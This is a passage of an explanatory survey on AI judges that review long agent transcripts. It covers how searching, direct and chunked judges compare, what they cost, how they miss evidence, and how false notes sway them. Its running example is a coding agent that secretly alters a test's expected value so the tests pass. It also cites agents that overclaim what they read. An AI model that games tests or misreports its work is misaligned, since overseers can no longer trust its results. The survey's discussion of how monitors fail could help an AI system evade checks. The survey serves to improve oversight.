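The paired design makes it hard to judge a run by how finished it looks. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction from Qwen 3.6 27B, it called about 99% of the runs successful, including the failures. A judge given the instruction but only the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, balanced accuracy was 57.7%, so most of the evidence was in the intermediate screenshots.

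The direct judge received a small screenshot and the action for every step, all in a single call. For some models, Lù and colleagues merged four screenshots into one image to save space. The agentic judge worked in a coding harness, such as Codex or Claude Code, with the transcript on disk. It could read the goal and the list of actions and open whichever screenshots it chose.

The next table gives results, as percentages, on the 528 hardest items for the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested with both direct and agentic judging. The last two columns show the change from direct to agentic judging.

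| Model | Direct judge, balanced accuracy | Agentic judge, balanced accuracy | Right on successes | Right on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 56.4 → 71.8 | 80.7 → 90.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 | 49.4 | 44.5 → 70.5 | 48.5 → 28.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 | 85.9 → 67.4 | 47.2 → 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 | 70.0 → 65.6 | 84.7 → 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 | 52.1 | 64.8 → 58.6 | 42.5 → 45.5 |
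| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 | 95.2 → 77.1 | 43.9 → 52.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 | 93.8 → 75.3 | 61.5 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 | 63.0 → 61.7 | 57.1 → 31.9 |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.3 points, to the highest in the study. They lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's score by 7.2 points and made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With 528 items, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. Three of the four models that did worse with tools have open weights.

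The last two columns show that, with tools, every model except the two Gemmas caught more of the failures, but most of them also rejected more of the successes. GPT-5.4 mini caught 71% of the failures, up from 47%, but accepted only 67% of the successes, down from 86%. Its average barely moved, but it had become a much stricter judge. This is an improvement for someone looking for bad runs, but someone choosing successful runs to train on would throw away more good data.

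GPT-5.5 is the only model that improved on both successes and failures. It opened about 12 screenshots per run, while Gemma 4 31B opened one. The three models in the table that opened the most screenshots (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini) all did at least as well with tools as without. So a model seems to benefit from tools only if it uses them, although eight models are too few to be sure.

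Lù and colleagues asked the judges to reject each failed run and name the kind of mistake. Even GPT-5.5, which did both for 78% of the runs that missed their main goal, did so for only 24% of those that reached the goal but did something harmful along the way, such as publishing content nobody had asked for. The forbidden edit to the tests is closest to this second kind of failure.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. The agentic judge could open screenshots at their original size, while the direct judge saw reduced ones, so sharper images may explain some of GPT-5.5's gain. The choice of hard items may also work against tools, because Lù and colleagues picked those that three open-weight models, including an earlier Qwen model, most often got wrong as agentic judges. But Qwen 3.6 27B also did better without tools on the 683 easier items, by 96.0% to 93.6%, so the choice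 of items can't fully explain its lower accuracy with tools.

### What AgentHorizon's judges cost, and what the harness did

GPT-5.5 averaged about 514,000 input tokens and 18.6 tool calls per run, at a cost of $0.40. Judging the whole benchmark would cost about $554. Token counts are a poor guide to price across models. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 8% more tokens than GPT-5.5 but cost $0.66 per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 2.7 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and cost $0.62. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.11.

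Lù and colleagues list runtime as a measure but report no figures for it. They also don't give prices for the direct judges, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.5's 12 extra points cost more or less than reading everything.

Accuracy also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex, which OpenAI makes, and 77.2% in OpenCode. With the same prompt and transcripts, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. The 20-point gap between Codex and OpenHands is larger than any model's gain from tools. Even in Codex, its best harness, Qwen 3.6 27B did worse than it had as a direct judge.

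*AgentHorizon* does not include a chunked judge. Its transcripts are recordings of people, so they contain careful work paired with the wrong instruction but lack the loops, crashes and gradual drift common in agents' runs. Newer models have come out since, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores probably understate what the best judges can do now. The study's more lasting result is that searching helped some models and hurt others, so developers need to test their own model and harness with and without search.

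Full reading can also be impossible. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another study of computer-use agents, tried to send judges every screenshot of a run in one request. With hundreds of screenshots, a request could reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large, while Claude, Gemini and the open-weight models returned errors.

### What a longer search buys

In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that use tools to find the error that first sent a failed run off course. After a judge answered, they prompted it three more times to challenge its answer and read evidence it hadn't yet opened. In a control version, they only asked it to reconsider.

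The tests covered several benchmarks, including a new one, MegaRCA-Mix, which has 50 failed runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens. On MegaRCA-Mix, the extra searching raised Opus 4.8's F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.471 to 0.608, while a plain request to think again raised it only to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, the request worked as well as the extra searching, and both raised F1 from 0.356 to 0.569.

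On *TRAIL*, Opus 4.8's first answer cost $1.59 per transcript and scored 0.482. After the three extra rounds, the total cost was $3.43 and the score was 0.543. The extra rounds more than doubled the cost but increased the distinct evidence the judge had read only from about 20,000 tokens to about 24,000. The rest of the added cost presumably went on reasoning and on resending what the judge had already read, as the formula predicts.

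Asking several times and taking a vote was worse value. Four independent answers from Opus 4.8 cost $6.52 per transcript, and the majority verdict scored 0.430, lower than a single answer. If all four judges stop in the same place, they will make the same mistake, and a vote can't correct it.

More searching did not always help. On two benchmarks of short transcripts, with median lengths of 7,200 and 2,400 tokens, the first pass had already covered nearly everything. Prompting GPT-5.5 to keep looking lowered its scores from 0.310 to 0.241 and from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because it abandoned correct answers. Extra searching also did not improve Opus 4.8's scores on the largest third of the MegaRCA-Mix records, where the median record was 3.4 megabytes. Raj and colleagues did not test a direct or chunked judge, so their study can't show whether reading everything would have done better on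 those records.

### No three-way test on agent transcripts

No study published in 2026 appears to compare direct, chunked and agentic judges on the same agent transcripts. The April guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls for rigorous comparisons of strategies and says that much current knowledge comes from informal experiments.

*MemTrace* (2026) comes close to comparing a searching judge, a direct judge and a chunked judge. It studies software that gives language models long-term memory, and its judges look through logs, which can be very long, for the earliest operation that caused a wrong answer. The chunked judge was "prohibitively slow" and did badly, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison and give no scores for it. They also cut the direct judge's input to the last 600,000 tokens of the log, which could remove the early operation that the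 judge had to find.

Studies that compare only two ways of reading disagree about which works better. In Who&When, an older benchmark of multi-agent transcripts, judges found the faulty step most often when they read the run step by step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), judges did best when they read everything at once. The researchers suggest that their transcripts had more steps, so the step-by-step prompts, which include all the earlier steps, grew too long for the model to use well. Token use also grows very quickly with the step-by-step method. Rereading the bug-fixing agent's run from the beginning at each of its 400 steps would take about 123 million tokens, around 200 times as many as one full read.

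The best result for piecewise reading is still Madvil and colleagues' large gain in precision on the software transcripts in *TRAIL*. On the same benchmark, Raj and colleagues instead measured the share of errors for which the judge named both the right type and the right place. GPT-5.5 with tools reached 14.3% on its first answer and 20.7% after the extra rounds. That is only a little better than the 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without tools in 2025. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much the tools contributed.

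A fair test would run all three judges with the same model, transcripts and criteria, and report the price of each. Using only transcripts short enough for the direct judge to read in full would leave out the longest runs, where searching should help most. Longer transcripts would have to be cut for the direct judge, and the choice of what to cut may determine the result.

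## How a searching judge misses evidence

Without a three-way test, the best way to tell when searching is safe is to look at how individual searches fail. In the 12-call search for the forbidden edit, the judge retrieved 44,000 of the transcript's 600,000 tokens, about 7%. The verdict is sound only if the other 93% contains nothing that would change it.

A searching judge can miss the decisive passage in four ways:

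- None of its queries match the passage.
- It stops searching before it reaches the passage.
- The passage appears in a list of search results, but the judge never opens it.
- It reads the passage and draws the wrong conclusion.

A developer needs to know why a judge missed evidence before choosing a fix. A bigger search budget can help a judge that stops searching too early, but not one that read the relevant passage and misunderstood it.

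### No query matches

Suppose the bug-fixing agent had never edited test_invoice.py directly. At step 212 it ran a script to tidy the repository's number formats, which changed the expected total from 104.50 to 104.49. The script's log contained only "formatting complete, 14 files updated", and the agent never listed the files that changed.

When the judge searches the file edits for "tests/", it finds only step 140, where the agent created a test file of its own. Searching the commands for "test_invoice.py" returns ordinary test runs, and searching the formatting script's output for the same name returns nothing. A search for commands that can rewrite files does find the script, but nothing in its log connects it to the tests. More queries built on the file's name would also fail, because the script's output never names the file.

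If three queries each find the evidence 60% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. But suppose that 30% of violations leave no trace of the file's name next to the change, so every query built on the name fails. To succeed 60% of the time overall, each query must then succeed in about 86% of the other cases. The chance that all three miss is

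0.30 + 0.70 × 0.14³ ≈ 0.30.

That is almost five times the figure for independent queries, and adding a fourth query or a fortieth can't bring it below 30%.

Queries that look for different traces are more likely to fail independently. In the altered example, the test still fails at step 209 and passes at step 214, so a query for tests that went from failing to passing would lead the judge to the right part of the run.

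Some evidence contains no text for a search to match. In the desktop runs that Setia and colleagues used, the harness recorded the text of the screen only before each decision, so the screen after the last action exists only as an image. They warn the judge in its prompt that it has to open the screenshot to see how the run ended.

### Nothing found, or nothing there

These misses do the most damage when the judge reports "no violation found," a verdict that is worded the same whatever the judge's miss rate. Suppose one run in five contains a violation and the judge never raises a false alarm. If it misses 6.4% of violations, 1.6% of the runs it clears still contain one, and that share rises to 7.0% if it misses 30%.

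*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out what it takes to support an auditable claim about an agent. Someone has to set the policy, scope and decision rule before the check, and the records have to cover everything in scope. A log that nobody has altered since signing is not enough, because someone may have trimmed it before signing. If the records are incomplete, the right verdict is "undecidable". The researchers argue this formally and have not tested the method.

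A search that finds nothing is weakest as evidence when the judge is checking for unrequested side effects, because these can be anything, whereas a criterion about the product tells the judge what to look for. This may be part of why GPT-5.5 did so badly in *AgentHorizon* on runs that reached their goal but did harm along the way. Lù and colleagues warn that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists and miss the action that makes the run unacceptable.

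Omitted steps are just as hard to detect. If the developer had asked for a full test run after the last edit and the agent had skipped it, the judge would have no passage to find.

Judges have trouble detecting omissions even when they can read everything. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took sound clinical notes drawn from recorded consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. The judge read the consultation and scored the notes. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored below the sound version in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question or taking votes changed how often the judges flagged notes, but not how well they distinguished sound notes from incomplete ones.

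Detection improved when the model had to list the facts that the consultation established and then check the note for each one. A pipeline that did this in several calls caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the sound ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. The single prompt still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, and both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

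*AbsenceBench* (2025) also found that language models did poorly at spotting what someone had removed from a text, and did much better when a placeholder marked the gap. Those models are old now, but a checklist with an empty row for each expected step might help a judge in a similar way. For the bug-fixing agent, the judge would replace "did the agent leave anything out?" with "is there a full test run after the last edit?" and list every test run to answer it.

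The checklist requires at least one search per item and covers only what somebody thought to list. Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so to find them the judge needs a complete account of what changed, such as a comparison of the workspace before and after the run.

### Stopping too early

In the 12-call search, the first page of results for "tests/" ended well before step 212. A judge that treated that page as the complete results would have cleared the agent.

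Other agents make this mistake often. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites that steer them towards worse products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hard version, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product when there was a better one further down the results. Agents frequently said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. The researchers point out that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are a fair sample.

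Search results listed in step order show the early steps first, so a judge that reads only the first page would miss many errors that come late in a transcript. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents and had annotators mark the decisive error in each. In 45.9% of the runs, that error came in the final third.

*DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites two earlier results on when models stop searching. In one, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. The other suggests that models may decide when to stop by a superficial rule, such as the number of turns they have taken, instead of checking whether they have found a decisive fact.

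One remedy is a program outside the agent that prevents it from stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes two cases in which such a program made an agent continue after it had tried to finish. The researchers had first rewritten the prompt, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass. In one case the agent kept its original answer after the extra work, so a longer search may cost more without changing the answer.

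Repeating similar queries is unlikely to help much. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on the same research questions. Neither the number of searches nor the size of the context budget explained which agents did best. The agents found useful evidence early or not at all, and later turns mostly returned redundant snippets. A program that prevents a judge from stopping should therefore ask for a different kind of evidence, as Raj and colleagues did when they told their judges to read what they hadn't yet opened.

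### Ruling from a search result

In a list of search hits, the harmless step 140 and the forbidden edit at step 212 look alike because both touch a file in the test folder. The judge has to open them to tell them apart.

In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) measured how often agents answer without opening a passage in full. Their agents answered questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, using one tool that returned five short excerpts per search and another that opened a full passage. On MuSiQue, one of three question sets, GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting answered 617 of 1,000 questions without opening a passage and got 22.5% of those right. When Roh and Han reran those 617 questions and required the model to open a passage first, it got 37.4% right.

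The rule was then applied to every question. If the agent tried to answer before opening a passage, the program rejected the answer and instructed it to read one. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.4 points across the three sets. An instruction in the prompt to read passages made the agent skip reading less often but didn't produce the same accuracy gain.

The rule can also lower accuracy. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini already opened passages more reliably, and the rule changed its accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points on 100 questions from each set. The 7-point loss came on a set that limited the agent to ten turns. Eight answers that had been correct became wrong with the rule, and in all eight cases the agent ran out of turns. A judge with a fixed number of tool calls could lose correct verdicts in the same way, so a developer who adds a reading rule should also raise the limit.

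Letting a model reason more doesn't guarantee that it will read more. When Roh and Han allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 1,024 tokens of private reasoning, the share of questions it answered without opening a passage rose by 5.7 to 42.6 points on all three question sets, and its accuracy fell. The models tested were all small and older, and they were answering trivia-style questions. A stronger judge probably skips reading less often, but a harness can easily check for this by counting verdicts that cite steps the judge never opened.

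### Answering from the wrong file

Sen and colleagues found that delivering search results as files usually lowered accuracy with grep, but they couldn't tell where the loss arose. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, traced a similar loss step by step. Their agents ran PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The program writes a long report and, if the agent asks, also writes chosen values to a second file with more digits.

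They delivered the report in six ways. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. The share of runs in which the agent saw no part of the report is calculated over all 158 questions. The other middle columns cover only the 137 questions with numerical answers.

| What the agent received | Saw no part of the report | Saw the right value, if the simulation produced it | Answered correctly, if it saw the value | Accuracy |
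|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report itself, cut at 100,000 characters | 0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| A list of the report's sections, to open as needed | 60.3% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| A keyword search over the report | 62.7% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| The report if it fitted, otherwise the list | 5.3% | 97.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| The list, with an instruction to answer from the report | 0% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
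| The list, with an instruction on how to round | 55.1% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had started and check whether any had produced the right value. They then searched everything the agent had received for that value and compared the value with the final answer. No model or person had to judge where a run had gone wrong. Accuracy is the product of the three rates (produced, seen, used) plus a share of lucky answers. For GPT-5.2, the product was about 60% with the report in view and 47% with the list, and hardly any of the difference came from the simulations.

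In one run by GPT-5.1, the report gave the acidity as 2.751, which was one of the four options, but the agent never opened the report. Its own file gave 2.75065, and it dropped the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750. GPT-5.2 did this in 26 of the 35 cases where cutting off digits led to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in one of 35, and it skipped the report in only about a tenth of its runs.

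Accuracy varied between repeated runs, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. On each of 131 questions, they stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point twice, once with the report in view and once with the list. Over three repeats, it answered 71.2% correctly with the report and 61.8% with the list.

Explaining how to round made no difference, but telling the agent which file to trust raised its accuracy to about 99% once it had seen the value. The loss also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear overall loss, although GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about 42% of runs.

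When several versions of the same fact are available, the judge may also rely on whichever is shortest. For example, the test runner's output, the agent's summary of it and the judge's own notes may all record how the tests went. Naming the authoritative source in the judge's instructions takes a few dozen tokens. The experiment didn't involve judges, so how often they rely on the shortest version is unknown.

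### Reading the right pages and still getting it wrong

Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, recorded which pages agents opened and compared this with what the agents got right. Nine models extracted information from 150 clinical trial protocols, the documents that specify how a trial will run. The protocols had a median length of 122 pages, and experts had marked the pages that contained the evidence.

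The gap was widest when the agents had to reconstruct a trial's timeline. Every agent opened at least 98.3% of the pages it needed, but the best recovered only 23.2% of the scheduled visits, and three recovered none. These scores understate how well the agents read, because a visit counted only if the agent also described its type and form of contact in the standard's terms. The agents often found the right visits but labelled them wrongly. The test also covered only three protocols, with 69 visits in total.

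A larger test, with 37 protocols, covers the schedules that show which procedures take place at each visit. Claude Opus 4.6 visited 96.0% of the necessary pages and scored 54.7 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra visited 84.8% and scored 86.8. Astra is a newer and stronger model, and its skill at reading tables evidently made up for the pages it missed. Still, missed pages accounted for 37.5% of the failing runs on this task.

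In 88.0% of the failing runs, the agents made errors when copying the rules on who could join a trial. Among passages they copied almost word for word, 167 had a changed comparison sign, such as "more than 100 metres" for "at least 100 metres", and 308 had a changed number. The forbidden edit involves a change from 104.50 to 104.49, so one such error could remove the evidence from the judge's notes.

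These agents were filling in forms, but the judges in *AJ-Bench* also made most of their errors after they had found the evidence. A verdict on a single criterion does leave less room for copying errors than a form.

A second check can help. Lin and colleagues had a fresh session compare one agent's draft with the protocol and report errors with page numbers for the agent to fix. This raised the score on the rules for joining the study from 72.2 to 82.3. It made no difference on naming the disease under study, where the difficulty was knowing the right term.

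### Rules about what the judge must read

The simplest rule is a minimum coverage, such as 30% of the transcript. It helps little if the judge picks its passages badly.

Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, tie the reading requirement to the verdict instead. Their agentic judge studies coding agents that receive notes from earlier tasks, and rules on whether the agent used each note and whether it helped. The judge can search the transcript and open parts of it, but only text it has opened in full, and that is still in its context, counts as read. Search excerpts don't count. A program checks each answer against rules like these:

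- To cite a step, the judge must have read the whole step, including its tool results.
- To rule that the agent made no use of a note, it must have read every step in which the agent could have used it.
- To rule that a note helped or harmed, it must have read from the point where the agent received it to the end of the run.

If the judge hasn't read enough, the program sends the answer back with a list of what is missing. It sent back 949 of 15,271 answers, including some for faulty formatting. In 627 cases, the judge had found little or no use of the note before reading all the required steps.

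The extra reading changed a rating in only 17 of the 809 returned answers that the program could compare with the final version. That may be because the judge's first answers were usually right: the agents acted on fewer than one note in 200, so "not used" was likely to be right. It may also be because the judge stuck to its first answer. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with human judgments, and the judge had the rules from the start, so the study can't show how much the rules improved accuracy. Judging took an average of five calls and about 150,000 input tokens per answer, three-quarters of them cached.

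Such rules get expensive on long runs. If the judge of the bug-fixing agent had to open all 400 steps before ruling "no violation", it would need 150 retrievals of 4,000 tokens each. By the earlier formula, that comes to 46 million input tokens, 76 times as many as a single full read. Even with caching, it would cost about eight and a half times as much as a full read.

A narrower rule could require the judge to open every step that changed a file. The running example has 38 such steps, totaling about 57,000 tokens. In the version with the formatting script, the rule works only if the harness detects file changes itself instead of relying on the agent's edit tool calls.

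The harness should also keep count of what the judge has read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), some agents reported that they had read files in full when they had left at least one unopened. Others opened every file but didn't read every line. A judge's note that it "checked every edit" could be wrong in either way.

### A cheap pass over the whole transcript

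A program can check every step before the judge starts, using almost no compute. *Transect* (2026), a tool for studying long agent runs, has scanners that extract recorded facts, such as the number of tool calls in each turn, without calling a model. Other scanners use models to label the agent's behaviour, and the researchers caution that these labels can be wrong. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* similarly suggests an overview of the whole transcript first, then precise scans of chosen parts. HackDetect's pointers serve the same purpose.

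Where a program can prove a violation, the judge need not confirm it. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and colleagues combine the two results as

Ŷ = M + (1 − M)J,

where M is 1 if the mechanical check proves a violation and 0 otherwise, and J is the judge's verdict on the same scale. If M is 1, the result is a violation whatever the judge says. The judge's verdict counts only when the check has proved nothing. A missed search therefore can't erase a proven violation, but the judge also can't correct a faulty check. That is safe when the check looks for a secret code that an agent could get only by breaking the rules. It would be less safe for a comparison of test folders, because the developer might have approved the change halfway through the run. There the comparison should tell the judge where to look and leave the verdict open.

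For violations that no fixed rule describes, a cheaper model could read the whole transcript in chunks and flag steps for the judge to open. The 20 chunks of the bug-fixing agent's run total 720,000 tokens. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much per token, this pass costs as much as 72,000 tokens at the judge's price. With the cached search, the total is about 150,000 tokens, a quarter of the cost of a full read by the judge. The cheaper model can raise some false alarms, since the judge checks each flag, but it must be able to notice that a formatting script might have changed the tests.

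### Separate judges with different evidence

Several judges can cover for one another only if they miss different things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine models that labelled the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The researchers estimate the panel's worth as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

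where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, n is 2.18, so the nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, which means that no number of such judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. A second judge may therefore help more if it reads different material than if it comes from another company.

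Giving judges different evidence helps, but their misses still overlap. In the harm study, which covered 127 harms, the transcript judge and the state judge had 18 misses in common. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 11 in common.

Judges can also read the same transcript in different ways. Liang and colleagues run three audits with one model. The first reads the run as a whole, the second works backwards from each requirement in the question, and the third follows the agent's decisions in order. A fourth call compares the three reports with the passages they cite, and can choose one report over the other two if its evidence is better. With GPT-5.5, this method found the exact step of the decisive error in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best of the other methods they tested. The transcripts averaged only 65,000 tokens, so each audit could read the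 whole transcript. For a 600,000-token transcript, three audits would require three full reads or three searches.

*VeriCUA* (2026), a method for checking computer-use agents, runs up to three audits that search forwards for support and backwards for refutation. A requirement passes only if every completed audit found support for it, and fails only if separate checks produced refutations that agree. Requiring agreement protects honest agents from being failed because of a single misreading. But the method would not fail the forbidden edit if only one audit opened step 212, so a developer looking for rare violations would do better to act on one well-cited refutation and accept more false alarms.

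## Judges swayed by what they read

A judge can open step 212, see the changed total and still clear the bug-fixing agent. Its verdict depends on how it weighs that step against the rest of its context, such as the agent's closing report or a note about the run in the judge's prompt. Judges often receive such notes, for example when a harness passes along a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check.

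### One false sentence in the prompt

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong note affects agentic judges. Four models judged about 980 runs by other agents on the file, database and web-research tasks from *AJ-Bench*, bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The judges could read the whole transcript and investigate the result with tools, for example by running code, querying a database or searching the web. Fixed checks included with each dataset determined the right answers.

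Each judge first ruled on each run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then ruled three more times with a one-sentence note added to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. The note always contradicted the judge's own verdict and gave no evidence. After a pass, the judge read that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident that some requirements were unmet. After a fail, it read that the expert had found every requirement met.

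| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Right verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note | Accuracy with false notes only | Accuracy with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

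False notes overturned 730 of the judges' 2,876 correct verdicts, about a quarter. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false ones, so a developer who picks a judge by its accuracy without notes may pick the one that is easiest to mislead.

All four judges changed their verdicts more often in response to true notes than to false ones. The evidence may still have influenced them, but each judge was probably also least sure about the runs it got wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, the notes corrected 81 verdicts and made 78 wrong, even though about three-quarters of the notes were false.

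The damage varied a lot between datasets. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3 abandoned 36 of 47 on the database tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges stick to correct verdicts more easily when they can run tests, as they can on SWE-bench. That can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.7 abandoned 37% there. Sonnet 4.6 was also judging an agent that ran on the same model on SWE-bench, and it may favour its own work.

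### Checking the database, then deferring to the expert

In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a table. When there was no note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their identifiers and required fields, and looked up a few individual records. Everything matched, and the judge passed the run with 0.99 confidence.

Given a note that an expert had verified the agent's failure, the judge ran the same kinds of checks and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It recounted the records and found 200 again. Then it failed the run with a confidence of 0.70 and explained, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It listed the expert's claim as evidence alongside the database results that contradicted it.

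Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, and they found two other ways in which a false note led to a wrong verdict:

- **Under-investigation.** An agent had to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but it built its own table of 12 rows and analysed that. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. Told that the work was complete, it stopped at the 12-row table after 11 tool calls instead of 30 and scored it 95. It noticed that the data looked like a sample and called this a minor concern.
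- **Hallucination.** An agent sorted nine files into the right folders. The judge confirmed this, then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup copy that the grader would not check. Its own commands had shown that the backup copy was the folder under evaluation.

A panel of three models compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. It attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's errors and 75% of Opus's to over-trust, though the paper gives the Opus version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others. The two open-weight judges made more errors of the other two kinds, under-investigation and hallucination. Three people then labelled 97 of the overturned verdicts without seeing the panel's answers. Their majority label was over-trust in 73% of cases, under-investigation in 18% and hallucination in 9%. The panel had chosen hallucination about three times as often as the people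 did. Its strongest member, Opus 4.7, agreed with the people slightly more often than the panel as a whole did.

The right fix depends on what caused the error. A rule about what the judge must read could have sent it back to the salary tables, but it would not have helped with the customer records, where the judge already had all the evidence it needed.

More searching may not help either. The two Claude judges gave way more often in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of just over 0.2, while the open-weight judges gave way less often. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to look harder won't fix the problem. But the correlation doesn't show that extra searching makes a judge easier to sway, because the judges chose how long to search, and an unsure judge may both search longer and give way more easily.

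### Which notes do the most damage

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues changed only the wording of the note. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each failed run contained. The note named every kind on the list. The researchers measured what share of the kinds the judge had left unmarked it then marked with the note, so 0% means the note changed nothing and 100% means the judge accepted all of it. There was no answer key, so some of the added marks may have been right.

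| What changed | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the note asks for | States that the run contains the errors | 46% to 65% |
| | Asks the judge to check for the errors | 22% to 24% |
| Who it comes from | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Nobody named | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI judge | 38% |
| How sure it sounds | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

This matters when a developer uses a cheaper model for a first pass over a transcript. If that model reports that the bug-fixing agent broke the rule at step 212, the judge may repeat that verdict even when it is wrong. A request to check steps 140 and 212, which both touch test files, still directs the search to step 212 but leaves the verdict to the judge. HackDetect works this way, since its rules pass on events without a verdict.

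The effect also depended on where the note appeared. With the strongest wording, it was 77% in the system prompt, 66% in a user message at the end, and 43% in an assistant message at the end of the transcript. So judges seem to give more weight to their own instructions than to the transcript they are examining. That fits the small test by Setia and colleagues, in which a judge with access to the files caught every harmful run even when the agent's instructions contained a claim of authorisation.

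Notes that alleged failure usually swayed judges more than notes that alleged success. In web research, notes alleging failure overturned 53% of correct passes, while notes alleging success overturned 14% of correct fails. Three of the other four datasets showed the same pattern, but SWE-bench Verified showed the reverse, with 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails overturned. A misleading note is therefore usually more likely to make a judge fail a good run than pass a bad one.

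Even a note that doesn't sound authoritative can mislead a judge. Brown and colleagues also tried a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over every pairing of judge and dataset, this remark overturned 11% of correct verdicts, while the expert's note overturned 31%.

### Defences against a misleading note

Brown and colleagues tested four defences with Sonnet 4.6:

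| Defence | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A page of judging advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that requires specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that overturns a fail if it cites no specific failure | 16% | 29% |

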